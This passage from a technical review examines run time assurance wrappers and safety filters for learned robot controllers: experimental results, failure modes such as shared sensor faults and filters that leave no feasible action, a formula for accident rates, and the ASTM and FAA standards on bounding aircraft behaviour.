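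The zero may not hold on a real car, where the rollout-based filter would face more model error. The filter could predict the car's motion with the kind of simulator the car was driving in, so it faced little or no such error.

### Policies that learn to work with their filter

*Turning Safety into Competence* extends the theorem to two competing players. In its touchdown game, two four-legged robots start at opposite ends of a field 5.2 m long and 3 m wide, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

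If both robots have perfect filters and neither can gain by changing its policy in the filtered game, then neither could gain by switching to another safe policy in the original game. A perfect filter lets a safe policy through unchanged, so any safe policy that did better in the original game would also have done better in the filtered one. The result does not cover opponents that break the safety rules.

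The researchers first trained a filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the playing policies with the filter on and no penalty for interventions. A robot that the filter keeps stopping loses games, so the policies still had a reason to learn tactics that need fewer corrections.

The resulting policies won 76.5 per cent of their games against a pool of nine methods. The strongest opponent won 11 percentage points more games than it lost against them, compared with 54 to 75 points against the other methods. The pool included reckless opponents without filters, so the policies held up better than the theorem guarantees. But their filter was far from perfect, and they still broke a rule in 10 per cent of games.

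Each policy also played ten rounds as attacker and ten as defender on a real robot against a human. The policies trained with the filter scored in seven rounds and held the line in seven, and they broke a rule in two attacking rounds and one defending round. The best policies trained without a filter scored in five rounds and held the line in six, and they broke a rule in four attacking rounds and two defending rounds. Ten rounds in each role are too few to tell whether differences this small are real.

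Zhang and colleagues trained a humanoid robot with 29 joints to follow walking commands while keeping its whole body out of protected areas that represent people. It stayed out in 99.95 per cent of 4,096 simulated runs, compared with 80.4 per cent for an ordinary walking policy. It also earned 97 per cent of the ordinary policy's return. They trained the ordinary policy separately, so the comparison does not show how the new policy would walk without its filter.

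In a harder task, the robot received a push at the start of each run. It stayed out of the protected area in 85.5 per cent of runs with the filter, compared with 21.5 per cent under the ordinary policy. The filtered robot's return was about a third lower because it sometimes gave up its balance and fell away from the protected area. This happens because the filter chooses the action with the least predicted harm when it finds no safe one. This method avoids the case where a quadratic program has no solution, but the prediction comes from a neural network and has no formal guarantee. The tests on a real robot were demonstrations without failure counts.

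Zhang and colleagues also found that a policy can affect the quality of a learned filter. When they trained the policy without filtering its actions, the share of safe runs in the car task fell from 100 to 98.4 per cent, even with the filter on during testing. They suggest that the policy proposed more unsafe actions, which filled the training data and made a good filter harder to learn.

The agents in *Learning When to Act* had a stronger incentive to avoid interventions, because each one carried a 100-point penalty. The agent chooses a command and how long to hold it. The wrapper predicts where the machine will be at the end of that time and, if the prediction crosses a limit, applies a standard backup controller for the shortest time allowed. Agents trained with SAC triggered no interventions in tests on a pendulum, a cart and pole, and a drone moving in a vertical plane. PPO could not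 learn the pendulum task well in the same setting, and some of its agents kept triggering interventions.

The SAC agents triggered no interventions, so they did not depend on the wrapper in the conditions tested. The agent that flew a more detailed drone with 12 state variables also triggered none, but its wrapper had no valid guarantee. This is because the backup controller is unstable in the wrapper's linear model, even at its shortest holding time of 0.04 seconds. The drone's safety in those tests came from the policy.

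A wrapper that rarely intervenes can start to do so often when the machine changes. When the mass in the cart-and-pole task was reduced by 30 per cent and the agent was not retrained, the wrapper intervened on 13.9 per cent of steps and the average holding time fell by 37 per cent, though every episode still finished safely. Training with masses that varied by up to 40 per cent removed the problem.

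### Adding a wrapper to a finished policy

The touchdown experiments also tested adding the same filter, after training, to the policies that had trained without one. They included a second game, in which one robot attacks and the other defends. The table gives the percentage of games won.

| Training method | Touchdown game, no filter | Touchdown game, filter added | Attack and defence, no filter | Attack and defence, filter added |
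|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0 | 51.3 | 68.1 | 46.0 |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 52.8 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 41.6 |
| Penalty that adapts during training | 37.2 | 44.6 | 63.0 | 49.5 |
| Limit on expected violations (CPO) | 37.6 | 40.5 | 22.3 | 30.6 |
| Trained with the filter | – | 76.5 | – | 77.5 |

In the touchdown game, the filter raised the share of games without a violation for every method, by up to 22 percentage points, and had little effect on win rates. In the attacking and defending game, three of the four methods won fewer games with the filter than without it. The win rate of the method that had won most without a filter fell by 22 percentage points, while its share of games without a violation stayed at about 69 per cent. *Turning Safety into Competence* attributes the weak results to policies that had never encountered the filter before and kept proposing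 actions that it had to correct.

Results are better when the policy's normal behaviour already lies inside the limits. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, put a minimal-change filter around a published policy for a seven-joint robot arm, which had been trained without safety limits. The filter made no measurable difference to the arm's path as it moved back and forth between two points. When the arm started from an unfamiliar position, the policy alone drove a joint past its limit and the arm shut itself down. With the filter, the arm stayed within its limits.

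Another test used a Unitree H1 humanoid, whose walking policy had trained to respect limits on joint position and torque. Without the filter, the real robot still broke a limit 10.04 times per second. The better of two versions of the filter reduced this to 0.80, though each version ran for only about a minute. Almost all of the improvement came from torque violations, which fell from 8.97 per second to none. The policy had not trained on speed limits, and violations of these fell only from 1.05 to 0.80 per second with one version and rose to 1.32 with the other. In simulation, both versions eliminated violations.

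The filter enforced the listed limits but did nothing to keep the robot upright. In simulation with fast walking commands, the bare policy usually ended a run by breaking a joint limit, after a median of 2.6 seconds. With the filter, every run ended in a fall, after about 3 seconds. Falling is less likely to damage the joints, but if no rule covered it, the safety record would show no violations.

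### Where a permanent wrapper falls short

Model error partly explains why the humanoid's results differed between simulation and hardware. The robot's official model was more than 8 kg, or over 10 per cent, too light. Muraccioli and colleagues added known masses to the model and used a program that estimates unexplained forces while the robot moves. They also show that if the remaining acceleration error never exceeds δ, a joint's speed settles at most δ/λ above its limit, where λ sets how quickly the filter lets the speed approach the limit. For example, with an error of 1 rad/s² and λ of 10 per second, the excess is at most 0.1 rad/s. Raising λ reduces the excess but lets the joint approach its limit faster.

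Measurements are another source of error. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, trained networks to fly one spacecraft around another, then added a minimal-change filter and used drones in a laboratory to imitate the flight. To test the filter, they paired it with a controller that steered straight into the other spacecraft. When the filter used the simulated position, it kept the simulated spacecraft at the required distance of 10 m. When it used the drone's measured position, the controller still never reached the other spacecraft, but both the simulated and the measured positions crossed the boundary of the safe set, then settled near it.

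The network controller also performed poorly with measured positions. Its thrust commands became erratic, and the drone drifted towards the laboratory wall. A separate wrapper, designed for the drone rather than the imaginary spacecraft, prevented a collision.

A quadratic program can also have no solution when the robot most needs one. Muraccioli and colleagues saw this only when the simulated humanoid walked over uneven ground. The rate was about 5 per cent with one version of the filter and 11 per cent with the other. They tried two responses, damping the joints until a solution existed again and returning control to the learned policy with its torques capped. Median survival was 10 to 11 seconds in every case. With the second response, the policy's own behaviour matters even if nobody switches the wrapper off.

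A wrapper can also keep a machine safe but prevent it from ever finishing its task. Suppose the robot with velocity commands is 2 m from a wall, its goal is directly behind the wall, and the policy steers straight at the goal at 3 m/s. With α at 0.5 per second, the filter limits the approach speed to half the remaining distance per second. The robot slows down and after 10 seconds is about 1.3 cm from the wall. It has no sideways speed, so it stays there indefinitely.

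Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, say that shields that wait until the agent is about to do something unsafe commonly leave it stuck or oscillating at the edge of the safe set. Their shield checks whether the policy will stay safe for several steps. If not, it copies the agent's table of action values, updates the copy by simulated practice with the shield on, and picks an action from the result. A final check blocks any unsafe action. In small grid worlds, looking a few steps ahead could be enough to find the best route. The argument that the shield finds the best action requires a complete model and surroundings that do not move.

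The computing time a filter needs depends heavily on the machine. The humanoid's filter took about 0.35 of the 2.5 milliseconds available between commands, a much smaller share than the joint filter for 20 robots needed. A learned filter can be faster still. Zhang and colleagues found their network ran 18 times faster than a search through 1,025 sampled actions.

Limits may also change after training. A wrapper can adopt a new limit immediately, as when Muraccioli and colleagues added speed limits and collision checks to the humanoid without retraining. But the policy still proposes actions suited to the old limits. If engineers decide that the vehicle must stay 3 m from the wall, the filter requires braking at 0.42 m/s² or more when the vehicle is 10 m away and moving at 4 m/s. An agent that had learned to propose accelerating at exactly 0.74 m/s² there, which the old filter allowed, now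 triggers the filter at once. The theorem about perfect filters no longer applies either, because the filter in service differs from the one in training.

### How often the wrapper and the agent fail together

If the wrapper is down for one hour in every 10,000, a careful agent can be a thousand times safer than a dependent one, but only if the careful agent is no more likely to act unsafely during outages than at other times.

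A sensor shared by the agent and the monitor breaks this condition. Suppose the vehicle is 10 m from the wall at 4 m/s, but a faulty sensor reports 20 m. The agent proposes accelerating at 2 m/s², which would be safe at 20 m. The monitor uses the same reading, calculates that after another second the vehicle could still stop with 6 m to spare, and approves. One second later the vehicle is 5 m from the wall at 6 m/s and cannot stop. The wrapper worked as designed, and the log contains no intervention. An agent that had passed every wrapper-off test in simulation would have crashed too.

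Let w be the share of hours in which the wrapper does not protect the machine, p the chance that the agent causes an accident in an ordinary unprotected hour, and β the share of wrapper failures whose cause also makes the agent unsafe. The accident rate per hour is then about

w × [(1 − β)p + β].

The table uses this formula with w at one in 10,000.

| Wrapper failures that also mislead the agent | Careful agent (p = 1 in 1,000) | Dependent agent (p close to 1) |
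|---|---|---|
| None | one accident in 10 million hours | one in 10,000 hours |
| 1 per cent | one in 910,000 hours | one in 10,000 hours |
| 10 per cent | one in 99,000 hours | one in 10,000 hours |
| All | one in 10,000 hours | one in 10,000 hours |

If one wrapper failure in ten has a shared cause, the careful agent is only about ten times safer than the dependent one, instead of a thousand times. Improving the agent further would prevent almost no accidents, because shared failures cause nearly all of them. Giving the monitor its own sensor would help more.

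Difficult conditions have a similar effect. If a wrapper fails mainly on uneven ground, as the humanoid's filter did, the relevant value of p is the agent's accident rate on uneven ground, which may be far above its average rate.

An alarm that stops the machine when the wrapper fails would shorten the time the machine runs unprotected, but a dependent agent may leave little time to stop it. Without the wrapper, the most dependent pendulum agents of Hamilton and colleagues dropped the pendulum after about three seconds. The alarm must also be able to stop the machine without relying on whatever has just failed.

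Two independent layers are valuable partly because they make it practical to test against civil aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. If the wrapper fails in one hour in 10,000, the agent can have at most one accident in 100,000 unprotected hours. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300,000 simulated hours, or 34 years, without an accident, which many simulators running in parallel could complete. But the simulator would have to represent the real conditions, and fewer than one wrapper failure in 100,000 could have a cause that also makes the agent fail, which is much harder to establish than the agent's accident rate.

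### What aviation bodies accept

Aviation authorities have taken an interest in run time assurance because learned controllers, such as neural networks, do not fit well with design-time assurance, their usual approach. That approach requires developers to show that they specified, wrote and tested each component to a standard that reflects how dangerous its failure would be.

NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) jointly funded a comparison of the two approaches, *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020). It works through the design of a hypothetical electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically. The run time assurance version uses simplex switching, with simpler software as the backup for a highly automated controller. The paper sets out the assurance work each approach would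 need, along with its possible advantages and disadvantages.

By then, the standards body ASTM International had published a standard for this kind of design, first issued in October 2017. NASA says the standard grew out of its own work on small drones, which attracted the FAA's attention and led ASTM to set up a working group. The current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021).

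The standard uses the term "complex function" for any component that has not gone through accepted aviation assurance, including one that uses machine learning. It describes simplex switching, with a "recovery function" as the backup. The monitor may watch the complex function itself, its effect on the aircraft, or both. Developers may use this arrangement instead of design-time assurance or together with it. ASTM wrote the standard mainly for drones, and its examples include ground collision avoidance and a machine-learning autopilot.

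The wrapper's components must meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment calls for. The complex function can remain unassured, so the scheme is compatible with an agent that depends completely on its wrapper, as long as the wrapper is as reliable as the assessment requires. In the formula, the developer must make w small enough to be acceptable even if p is 1. The standard leaves integrating hardware and software to a separate part of development, so developers have to rule out shared hardware failures there.

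The ASTM standard is an industry practice, and meeting it does not by itself amount to approval. When ASTM wrote the 2021 edition, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones that contain complex functions.

### Conditions that favour each choice

Keeping a wrapper around a dependent agent is reasonable when engineers can verify the wrapper to the level the hazard requires and have an accurate model of the machine. It also helps if the machine can reach a safe condition quickly. A factory arm that can stop within a fraction of a second is a better candidate than an aircraft, which has to keep flying after a fault. The engineers should train the agent with the same wrapper it will have in service, as the touchdown results suggest. They should also treat every loss of the wrapper as an emergency and have a separate way to stop the machine.

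Removing the wrapper makes sense when its drawbacks outweigh the protection it provides. The machine may lack the computing power or communication links to run it, as with the large teams of robots, or the wrapper may override a good policy so often that the task fails, as in one of the spacecraft docking tests. Even then, the policy must have passed tests without the wrapper in all the conditions it will meet, including crowded or unusual ones. An occasional violation must also be tolerable, because hundreds of test episodes without an accident are not enough to show that the accident rate is very low.

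For most machines that can hurt people, the better choice is to keep the wrapper on in service but train the agent to stay safe without it. Engineers can confirm that it does by running tests in simulation with the wrapper off. This approach makes training more complicated, and may reduce performance if the agent learns to keep further from the boundary than it needs to.

This arrangement also gives the engineers an early warning. If an agent normally triggers no interventions, even a few are a sign that something has changed, such as the mass of the cart and pole. A dependent agent triggers interventions all the time, so the same change would be much harder to notice in its log. A fault in a sensor that the agent and the wrapper share may trigger no interventions, so the engineers also need to compare the sensor's readings with an independent measurement.
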